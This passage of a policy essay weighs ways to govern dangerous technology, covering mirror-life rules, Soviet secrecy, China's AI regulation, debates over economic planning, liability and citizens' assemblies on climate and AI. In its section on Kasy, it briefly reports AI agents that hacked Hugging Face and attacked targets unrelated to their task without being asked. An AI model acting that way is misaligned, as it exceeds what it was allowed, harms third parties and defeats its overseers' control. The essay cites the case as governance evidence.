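The strongest measure so far is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms as part of a wider ban on experiments that make germs more dangerous. Scientists who fail to report such work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But stopping privately funded work would take a new law, according to the policy. In September 2026, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned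 mirror-life research by statute.

The policy has also drawn objections that have little to do with mirror life. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the policy's broad definitions will block research the country needs against ordinary diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A narrower rule might win more support from scientists. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, argues for a few clear red lines instead of sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on making a whole mirror organism would be one such line. Scientists disagree more about prohibiting some of the components, because they might also help drug makers.

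For now, biologists give up little by not making mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in it, since chemists could make the useful mirror molecules without it. That could change. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was completely safe. The number of people able to try will also grow as the technology gets cheaper. If that number rose from 5 to 50, the table above suggests that a rule relying only on good judgment would become very unreliable. Governments therefore have good reason to pass laws while the number is still close to zero.

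### Who was left out

The scientists who organized the Asilomar conference left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Leaving out the military was a serious gap, because Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons program that would use the new techniques. The organizers probably could not have closed that gap, since a government hiding such a program would not have discussed it in front of reporters.

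A small group also set the agenda for mirror life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces the inquiry to a suggestion from the biosecurity staff of Open Philanthropy, a private American funder. The scientists who published the 2024 warning now organize meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. People who have already concluded that something is dangerous may not be the best ones to organize the debate about it. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said that mirror bacteria would compete badly and were unlikely to survive. Tom Ireland reports that the evidence on whether mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is less certain than the evidence that most antibiotics would fail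 against them. Researchers could test immune evasion without making anything dangerous.

Still, the private funder looked for a danger while public agencies were paying scientists to work toward creating mirror life. People outside the field could hardly have raised the alarm, because almost none of them knew that mirror life was possible.

The best defense of the experts, that they had to act quickly, justifies only their decision to stop. Berg's committee got a worldwide pause in the time it took to publish a letter, whereas Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none of them. Once everyone has stopped, there is time to ask other people on what terms the work should resume, if at all. Cambridge did this in about seven months, with a moratorium in force. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) called for a discussion that includes governments,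 civil society and especially poorer countries, which mirror bacteria could harm disproportionately. WHO cites an estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away, so urgency would not justify the organizers in leaving the public out.

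## Planned economies and proposals for democratic planning

The Soviet Union had an economy without private companies for about sixty years. It still built an illegal biological arsenal and ran reactors with a known flaw, because its rulers were in an arms race and could hide almost anything from their own citizens. If competition for profit is what stops people from controlling dangerous technology, the Soviet Union should have controlled it better than countries with private companies.

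### The Soviet germ program and Chernobyl

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. It was then starting a massive expansion of its own program, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. According to FAS's *Biopreparat*, the organization had some forty sites, and about half its staff developed weapons while the rest worked on cures and antidotes. Outsiders learned the full extent of the program only after two defections (Chas 2022).

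Soviet secrecy led to deaths. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government kept to that story until 1992.

No shareholder profited from the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet leaders doubted that the United States had really ended its own program, as President Richard Nixon had announced in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check. Soviet ministries and laboratories also competed for budgets, much as companies compete for capital. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the country needed biological weapons, and the decision brought money to Soviet molecular biology.

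The Chernobyl reactor had a flaw in its control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to slow the reaction. The rods had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up instead. Engineers saw this happen at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers did not fix it and the operating instructions gave no proper warning. On April 26, 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which probably set off the surge that destroyed the reactor. People in Pripyat, the town beside the plant, carried on with their normal lives for a day and a half before the evacuation. Officials in Kiev, about 60 miles away, went ahead with the May Day parade. That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting that the operators were mostly to blame.

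Private companies also hide dangers. Tokyo Electric Power admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records. In 2008 it put off acting on an internal estimate that a tsunami could reach almost 16 meters at its Fukushima plant, and in 2011 a tsunami wrecked the reactors. After the disaster, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which published its findings within about a year. Soviet citizens had no parliament, court or newspaper that could force a ministry to disclose such facts. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence that abolishing profit is not enough to prevent concealment, but only weak evidence about democratic planning, which the Soviet Union never tried.

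### What China's government can order AI companies to do

China has private companies and billionaires, but the Communist Party can overrule any of them. In November 2020 regulators halted the initial public offering of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest up to then, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week, and no American official could have taken either step so quickly.

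The Chinese government has similar power over AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the chatbot has to uphold "core socialist values". These rules exempt research that a company keeps in-house, which is also the main gap in the European Union's AI Act. Other orders push companies to go faster. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030.

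Within these limits, Chinese companies compete as hard as American ones. After the start-up DeepSeek released a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97 percent and Baidu made two models free. Local governments also compete, by offering start-ups subsidized computing. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked in a speech whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that even the head of the Party has trouble stopping his own officials from racing one another.

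Xi Jinping could probably still halt large training runs in China with one order, without needing a parliamentary majority. He has not done so, and the rivalry with the United States is an obvious reason. In 2017 the government set a national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Few people take part in these decisions. Chinese regulators published a strict draft of the chatbot rules in April 2023 and softened it by July, after companies and academics objected. Ordinary citizens could also send in comments, but they can't vote the officials out or start an independent campaign against them. China can make decisions binding, as collective decisions need to be, but the people affected have no real forum.

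### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Even honest, elected planners would face another problem. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railroad. A private company adds up the prices of steel, land and labor and compares the total with what customers will pay. If the state owns every steel mill and all the land, nobody buys or sells steel or land, so neither has a market price. The planners then cannot tell whether the railroad would be worth more than the resources used to build it.

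The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. A board announces a price for steel. Factory managers order what they need at that price, and mills produce steel until the next ton would cost more than the price. If the factories order 12 million tons and the mills offer 10 million, the board raises the price until the two match. Lange thought markets also found prices only by trial and error, so socialism could have efficient prices without private owners.

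Friedrich Hayek objected that Lange took the hardest part for granted. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much economic knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a particular vessel is sailing half empty. Nobody could report all of it to a board in time, but prices make such reporting unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

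Hayek also thought that people can trade without a common purpose. A miller can sell flour to a baker whose religion and politics he detests. Planning, by contrast, requires agreement on what matters most. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek warned that a parliament would never agree in such detail and would end up leaving the choices to increasingly powerful officials.

The empty shelves in Soviet shops support Hayek on ordinary goods. Morozov's *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* quotes James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who took the argument further in 1991 by arguing that even an all-knowing, benevolent planner could not use ideas that nobody has had yet. They valued markets mainly for letting people try new things. That is a good reason to let anyone open a restaurant, since a bad one closes and others learn from its mistakes, but not to let anyone try something that might kill everybody,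 because nobody would be left to learn.

### Can liability or insurance put a price on catastrophe?

Prices carry information only about things that people buy and sell. A shortage of tin makes tin more expensive, but if an AI company's training run has a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, nothing the company buys costs more. Hayek recognized the general problem in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he wrote that factory smoke and deforestation harm people other than the property's owner, and that society has to find some substitute for the price mechanism in such cases.

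One substitute is to cap the total and let companies trade permits under the cap. In 1990, Congress capped the sulfur dioxide that American power plants could emit and let their owners buy and sell permits. Trading shifted the cuts to the plants that could make them most cheaply, but Congress had to choose the total first. If companies traded permits for large training runs, somebody would still have to decide how many to issue.

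Liability can fail to make a company prevent a disaster when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for the whole disaster will buy it. But a company worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by only $20 million, and it takes the risk.

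The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed getting around this by making companies pay extra for near misses. For example, a type of AI failure might have a 10 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage and a one in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the large disaster is $10 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards. Courts could instead add $100 million in punitive damages each time the small failure happens, which also averages $10 million.

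This would give companies a reason to prevent failures that nobody could pay for. But it works only if small failures come first, and juries would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and in this example they would be a hundred times the actual harm.

Lawmakers could require AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. Such inspections worked for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, when insurers sent inspectors to look for faults that could cause explosions. Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped what the industry could owe. AI may be harder still to insure, because one flawed model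 could cause thousands of claims on the same day. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

National borders also limit liability and insurance, since an American court could do little to a developer with no assets in the United States.

### Benanav's economy with several goals

Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University, wants to keep markets but abolish profit. In *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (2025), the Spanish edition of an essay in *New Left Review*, he argues that an economy should pursue several goals at once, such as efficiency, good jobs and a healthy environment, and that no common unit can measure them all. In his view, experts can rule out a project that costs more than another and is worse in every respect, but people have to choose among the rest by voting.

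The design uses two digital currencies that nobody can exchange for each other:

- People receive credits as a basic income and as wages, and can spend them only on their own consumption.
- Firms receive points and use them to pay for labor, rent and supplies. They can't save points, reinvest them or turn them into anyone's income.

A firm with high sales therefore can't use the proceeds to enrich its owners or build a bigger factory. To expand, it has to ask an elected investment board. In his conference slides, *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), Benanav suggests that society set aside about 20 percent of its resources each year and divide them among about twenty boards, each covering a field such as energy, health care or defense.

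Each board includes representatives of workers, consumers and communities. Benanav leaves open how these representatives should be elected. The people involved in each field could vote, parties could compete nationally, or a board could have one chamber elected each way. Firms submit public proposals, the board's staff check the costs, and the board votes on proposals until its budget runs out. If only one of several competing plans can go ahead, a majority decides. Members who think a proposal would damage long-term social goals can start a veto process. The firm can revise a blocked proposal and resubmit it later.

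Benanav's reply to a critic, *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter), gives the example of a school that wants to use AI. The school can try out existing tools without asking anyone. But a new AI system for a whole district would cost 20 to 30 million points out of an education budget of 100 million, so the school would have to persuade the board that the system matters more than anything else those points could buy.

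A frontier AI company would also need a public vote to fund a giant training run, because it could not pay for one from its earnings or from investors. Opponents could try to veto the run. This would work much like the license to train that Amodei's five principles come close to. It would also remove the commercial prize that drives much of the race in Gan's model, and let some of the people who would bear the risk vote on it.

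The boards would be less useful against dangerous projects that cost little. Firms can experiment within their ordinary budgets without a vote, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given result, so a project that needs a vote today might not need one in five years. A board elected by people who work in computing and people who use its products might also approve a risky model because both groups want it.

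Hayek would ask how the boards could know enough to choose well. Benanav partly answers this by letting firms keep buying from each other at prices they set. For investment, he relies on public data and on committees chosen by lot that review each firm's results. These reviews would judge firms more slowly and less clearly than bankruptcy does, but bankruptcy doesn't show whether a product endangers the public.

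### Kasy and control of the "means of prediction"

The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy would start with AI instead of rebuilding the whole economy. In his slides for *The Means of Prediction* (2025), he says he wrote the book to support a society "where we collectively decide our own future". He defines AI as automated decision-making that maximizes some measurable reward, so the political question is who chooses the reward. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), he answers that it is whoever controls four inputs: data, computing power, expertise and energy.

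Kasy's example is a Facebook feed. The posts that make Mark Zuckerberg rich may also harm teenagers' mental health, even though the algorithm does exactly what its owner wants. Better engineering would not help, because the conflict is between groups of people. Kasy therefore wants the people AI affects to control its objectives. He argues that changing those objectives requires leverage over the owners' profits, such as workers' ability to strike or voters' ability to tax or regulate.

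The MIT economist David Autor thinks these prescriptions will make many readers uncomfortable, but in his review (Autor, 2026) he supports the idea that ordinary citizens can judge what an AI system should aim for. For example, they do not need a doctorate in computer science to decide whether AI should obey copyright law.

Kasy's argument fits advertising and credit scoring better than catastrophic risk. It assumes that the system will pursue whatever objective people give it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task, though neither the company nor the public had asked them to. If nobody can reliably give a powerful system its objectives, a democratic vote on those objectives will not make it safe. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, similarly finds that Kasy's book concentrates on predictive AI and leaves questions open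 about systems that generate content or act on their own.

### Morozov's objection

The writer Evgeny Morozov thinks socialists have always treated technology as a neutral tool that a better government could put to better use. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that Benanav makes the same mistake. Companies designed today's chatbots to suit investors and to keep people using them, so the tools have those purposes built in. The tools also change what people want. Talking to machines became part of daily life without a vote, and people are working out what authorship or friendship means while they use them. If a board applied the public's values to AI, AI would already have helped to form those values.

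Morozov would rather have many experiments at once. A city might train a model on its own records for schools and clinics, and artists might build one for an endangered language. Benanav answers that he does not regard technology as neutral, and that Morozov ignores scarcity. Large AI systems need computing and electricity that a society could use for something else, so somebody has to choose which systems to build. Morozov replies that values handed down from a distant committee will feel alien to people, however democratic the committee is.

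Benanav's argument about scarcity is stronger than Morozov's. A city's language model is unlikely to endanger anyone, but for the most dangerous systems Morozov's approach would increase the risk, because each additional independent project is another chance for somebody to misjudge it. Morozov is right, though, that voters' values can change. People who already depend on AI for work and companionship may vote differently from people who don't, so a vote on whether to build something is more useful if held before everyone uses it.

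### If a rival country declines to join

None of these three proposals offers a good way to deal with a foreign rival. Benanav blames geopolitical competition as well as profit for distorting investment, but he does not explain in the slides or in his reply to Morozov what a board should do if another country races ahead. His list of boards includes a defense board with its own budget, which would have strong reason to fund the AI that other boards had refused.

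Benanav criticizes Soviet planners for putting output above every other goal, yet in a footnote he credits the same industrial policy with enabling the country to repel the Nazi invasion. This history suggests that a society under threat may give up its other goals to survive, and it can do so by majority vote. The danger could also arise before the new economy is complete, because Benanav's *Beyond capitalism* (2026) proposes replacing capitalism in stages, and a country that did this would have capitalist rivals throughout.

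His plan does have one advantage in negotiations. Investment proposals and payments between firms would be public, so foreigners could see whether the country was paying for large training runs, if its defense board also published its accounts. That could persuade a rival to hold back in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would only show the rival that it could go ahead without competition.

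The leverage Kasy relies on is weaker abroad, because American workers and voters have little influence over the profits of a Chinese company and none over an army. Morozov's city projects could not restrain a rival state or keep up with one. All three plans would also need a treaty, and inspectors would have as much trouble finding hidden chips as they would under capitalism.

### The Marxist answer

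Some Marxists think these reforms do not go far enough. Morley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that humanity lacks control over its technology because of the "anarchy of the market", and that it can gain control only by overthrowing capitalism. In his view, AI would then help elected committees plan the economy. He quotes the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, who said that man had mastered nature but was still "a slave to the blind forces of his own economy".

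Morley's own evidence is mixed. He writes that Amazon built far too many warehouses because its forecasting software projected that the pandemic surge in orders would last. He blames the pursuit of profit, but a planning committee that relied on the same forecast would have made the same mistake, perhaps for a whole country at once.

Trotsky had an answer to the problem of rivals. He believed that socialism could not survive in one country and that the revolution had to spread across the world, leaving no capitalist states to race against. This is more consistent than planning for one country and hoping the others follow. But it offers no protection until the revolution has spread, and AI companies expect to build superintelligence much sooner than anyone expects a world revolution.

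It also assumes that socialist states would not compete with each other. The Soviet Union stopped helping China build an atomic bomb in 1959, China tested its own in 1964, and in 1969 the two countries fought deadly clashes on their border. Trotsky's followers reply that neither country was truly socialist, because officials rather than workers ruled. If they are right, there has never been a case that could test whether socialist states would compete.

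## Citizens' assemblies on climate and AI

Organizers of a citizens' assembly choose a group by lottery to mirror a population, and the group hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. An assembly can take members from every country because it needs no state behind it, whereas an elected investment board would answer only to its own country. World assemblies met in 2021 and 2026, and both times about 100 strangers agreed on proposals about a global problem, though no government had to act on them.

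### Dividing 100 seats among eight billion people

Organizers usually invite many more people than they need. Those who volunteer give their age, sex, education and sometimes their political views, and a weighted lottery picks a group that matches the population on these traits. Members hear and question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator, draft proposals and vote on them.

A world assembly first has to divide its seats by region. With 100 seats, each one stands for about 82 million people.

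| Region | People (millions, 2025) | Exact share of 100 seats | Seats | Seats in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4,835 | 58.73 | 59 | 59 |
| Africa | 1,550 | 18.83 | 19 | 18 |
| Europe | 744 | 9.04 | 9 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 668 | 8.11 | 8 | 8 |
| Northern America | 388 | 4.71 | 5 | 5 |
| Oceania | 47 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

Each region first gets the whole-number part of its share, which fills 97 seats. The last three go to Africa, Asia and Northern America, which have the largest remaining fractions. Oceania gets no seats, although rising seas threaten several of its countries. The 2021 assembly instead drew points on a world map weighted by population, and it also had nobody from the Pacific islands. The organizers of the 2026 assembly slightly favored regions that climate change threatens, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

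An assembly this small can also differ from the public by chance. If 55 percent of the world favored a ban on some technology and 45 percent opposed it, a random group of 100 would start with a majority against the ban about 13 percent of the time.

### The world assemblies of 2021 and 2026

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate chose its members through two lotteries. The first picked points on a world map, and local organizations near those points recruited 675 candidates. The second chose one candidate per point. The members came from 49 countries. About a third had left school before the age of 12 or never attended, and about a third did not think climate change was a global crisis. Each received $600 for 68 hours of online meetings over 11 weeks.

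The members' question was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". A committee of experts chose it, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. The members' declaration called for limiting warming to 1.5°C, teaching about climate change in schools, and supporting poorer countries and people through the energy transition. Members presented a draft at the UN climate summit in Glasgow on November 1, two days after approving it, and finished the declaration in December, after the summit.

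*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that the assembly's declaration influenced climate policy. The organizers had no formal channel to the negotiators, and the assembly's broad question produced answers too broad for negotiators to use. Some of the evaluators had ties to the project, including the lead author, who had chaired one of its advisory committees, so they had no obvious motive to play down its results.

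The evidence on the discussions is mixed. Nearly all the members stayed to the end, and 97 percent of survey respondents found the experience valuable. But many treated the assembly as a class, with facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates. About two thirds needed a translator, and some translators cut long stories to a sentence or added their own opinions. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometers by motorbike to reach her translator, then back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

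Nobody denied climate change in the discussions that the evaluators studied, although many members had doubted that it was a crisis. Nobody criticized capitalism in depth either. The expert committee had given more room to steps possible within five years than to ideas such as "degrowth", which rejects endless economic growth. A lottery can bring in people with many different views, but the organizers' choice of evidence may determine which of those views they discuss.

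In the 2026 assembly, 105 people met for 14 three-hour sessions on food and climate. It had a narrower subject and better political connections, including the support of Brazil, which had presided over the 2025 UN climate summit. Members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 percent support. One was for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the meetings, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026).

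Rich Wilson, who wrote that account, works for the foundation that convened the assembly. He takes the shift as proof that people reach such views by themselves when they have time and evidence. The shift could also reflect which evidence the members saw. A second group that heard from different experts would help to tell these explanations apart.

When Brazil launched a "Citizens' Track" for the climate talks, a November 2025 press release on PR Newswire promised citizens "a direct, formal role". The organizers have since published *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track*, which still argues for a formal track. Wilson writes that it is up to governments whether they listen.

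### France's promise to its climate convention

Unlike the world assemblies, the French convention had the backing of a head of state who had promised to act. After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron's government convened 150 people chosen by lottery and asked them how to cut France's emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Members could choose the measures but not the target. Macron said he would pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation.

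The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4 percent tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. Ministers and parliament then weakened many others. The convention proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours, which stopped only three routes. Reporterre, an environmental news site, estimated that about a tenth of the proposals had survived unchanged, while the government counted far more as wholly or partly adopted. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

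The convention still changed a country's law, which neither world assembly has done. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reports that 70 percent of French people had heard of the convention, and that 62 percent of those backed most of its proposals. But Macron's promise had no legal force, and he could decide afterwards what it had meant.

### AI companies and a Swiss university ask the public

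AI companies have run their own experiments with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. A small model trained on the public version did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on tests covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

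OpenAI paid outside teams to design democratic methods, and said in advance that it would not be bound by the results. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people about its rules for model behavior, then adopted some of their suggested changes and declined others. Meta hired Stanford University to run a forum in which people learned about chatbots, discussed them in small groups and answered the same survey before and after. Most participants accepted chatbots drawing on a user's past conversations if the user was told. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach more countries but explore questions in less depth, because participants spend a short online session answering questions and rating one another's answers.

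| Project | Participants | Who set the question | Who could refuse the answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and its nonprofit partner | Anthropic | An experimental model, later one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs, 2023–24 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | OpenAI chose the theme, the teams the details | OpenAI | Prototype methods and a new team at OpenAI |
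| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta and Stanford | Meta | Meta promised no particular change |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people a round, in more than 60 countries | The Collective Intelligence Project | Every company and government | Public data on opinion |
| Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | A university center chose the subject, the members the issues | Every authority | A report with 20 proposals |

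The companies mostly asked how a chatbot should behave. None offered the public a vote on whether or when to train a stronger model. Good answers to their questions could make a product fairer without affecting the risk everyone bears.

The Swiss assembly was free to take up that risk. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the center, at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. People with university degrees made up 44 percent of the respondents and 49 percent of the volunteers. A weighted lottery then chose 40 members from the volunteers, which reduced the share with degrees to 37.5 percent. The lottery could not correct for interest in the subject, because it drew only from the 2.5 percent of invited people who had volunteered.

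The members met for four days in November 2025. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members ask for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their proposals would limit how capable AI may become.

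The assembly also shows how hard it is for an organizer to be neutral. The main lecturer came from the center that ran the event. The members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming the center's university among the recipients, and they left with a more favorable view of AI. They rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject cannot easily notice what a lecture leaves out.

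In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day stakeholder meeting on AI at the University of Edinburgh, and the resulting report called for a citizens' assembly. A world assembly on AI is still a plan. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the subjects for future meetings.

### Machines as mediators and stand-ins

Translation, facilitation and travel make assemblies expensive, so researchers have tried using AI to include more people. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team published an experiment with a system it named the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Britons in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system showed the group the statement predicted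 to win a vote based on those rankings. Members criticized it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, but the mediators were other participants, not professionals.

That system still needed people to argue. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers had to switch to a task where agents divided a fixed budget among four safety priorities and more for one meant less for another.

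In almost 6,000 of these budget discussions, agents won more for the people they represented if those people had told them to write at length or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or were built on one particular model also had more influence. These advantages have nothing to do with the quality of an argument. Participants who knew how to instruct an agent, or had a better one, would get more of what they wanted.

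Next, 746 real people compared three procedures. Most preferred taking part themselves, followed by being represented by an AI agent, and then by giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. But people who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the experiment didn't compare agents with a discussion among humans.

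In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who lose a vote still accept the result as fair, known as "losers' consent". An AI system interviewed participants about their working lives and predicted their views on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants could then explore a map of everyone's predicted views and hear people describe the experiences behind those views. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the map considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the other participants more, though they were not consistently more willing to engage with them.

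Nobody's wage depended on the outcome, so these participants lost nothing if the decision went against them. A tool like this can also raise acceptance of a bad decision, so it is only as good as the procedure it is used in. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) compares the algorithms on such platforms to a parliament's rules of order, because they determine who says what and when. An AI company that supplied the algorithm for a debate about AI would be writing the rules for a decision about itself.

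### Landemore, Dryzek and their critics

The political scientist Hélène Landemore argues that choosing decision-makers by lottery can produce better decisions as well as fairer ones. *Democratic Reason* (2012) argues that people with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem, and that a more varied group is likely to include someone who can get past it. Nobody knows beforehand which differences will help, so choosing at random is a sensible way to get them. *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving assemblies chosen by lot a central place in lawmaking, because elections favor people with money, confidence and connections.

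The philosopher Jonathan Benson replied in 2021 that the benefit of diversity shrinks as problems become larger and more complex. The 2021 Global Assembly partly supports his view, because members who treat experts as teachers add little beyond what the experts already provide. But his objection applies only to the technical part of a decision about AI, since expertise cannot settle how much danger to accept for faster medical progress.

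John Dryzek, a political theorist who helped to develop the idea of a global citizens' assembly, thinks critics should compare it with the existing ways for citizens to take part in global decisions. In his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, he argues that these are also poor. The UN's public consultations on its development goals were haphazard and mostly ineffective, and the nonprofits that attend summits come largely from rich countries. Compared with these, even an imperfect assembly is an improvement. That is a strong reason to hold assemblies and listen to them, but a weaker reason to obey them.

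In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that assembly members learn and change their minds while the rest of the public does not. The members then no longer think as the public does, even though they still resemble it in age and education. To follow their recommendations, everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and, unlike politicians, cannot vote out after a disastrous mistake.

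Supporters answer that assembly members have no donors to please and no election to win. That is an advantage when groups on both sides of AI policy are spending tens of millions of dollars on campaigns. But members' independence depends partly on assemblies having little power. If 100 people could stop a product worth billions, companies and governments would have good reason to bribe or threaten them.

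### How an assembly could get binding power

Some governments have given assemblies more than advisory power. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, a permanent council chosen by lot has picked topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any.

A referendum goes further and also answers Lafont's objection, because all voters can judge the proposal. An Irish assembly recommended legalizing abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. The government had already committed to holding a referendum on the assembly's proposal, with a threshold of 60 percent. The proposal won 57.7 percent and failed.

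States could write a world citizens' assembly into a treaty, even though nobody can hold a world referendum. A treaty that caps AI training, as MIRI's draft would, could let governments raise the cap only if two thirds of a new assembly, drawn by lot from the world's population, approved. If the assembly refused, the old cap would stay in force and the existing inspectors would keep checking it, so the assembly would not need its own enforcers. The two-thirds rule would also guard against an unlucky draw. If the world were evenly divided, a random group of 100 would contain at least 67 supporters less than once in a thousand draws.

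The treaty could protect assembly members from pressure by keeping their names secret until they had voted, and by using a secret ballot. To limit the organizers' control, supporters and opponents of a higher cap could each choose half the experts, and members could call their own witnesses. The process would be slow, since the 2026 assembly took about six months from the first lottery to the last session. In an emergency, governments would have to stop the activity first and consult the assembly afterwards, as the city council did in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

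The United States and China would be the hardest to persuade. They would have about 21 of the 100 seats based on population, so the other members could outvote them. The two governments would also have to accept the assembly's veto before knowing how the assembly would use it. British Columbia's government accepted similar uncertainty, but it was not risking a lead over a rival.
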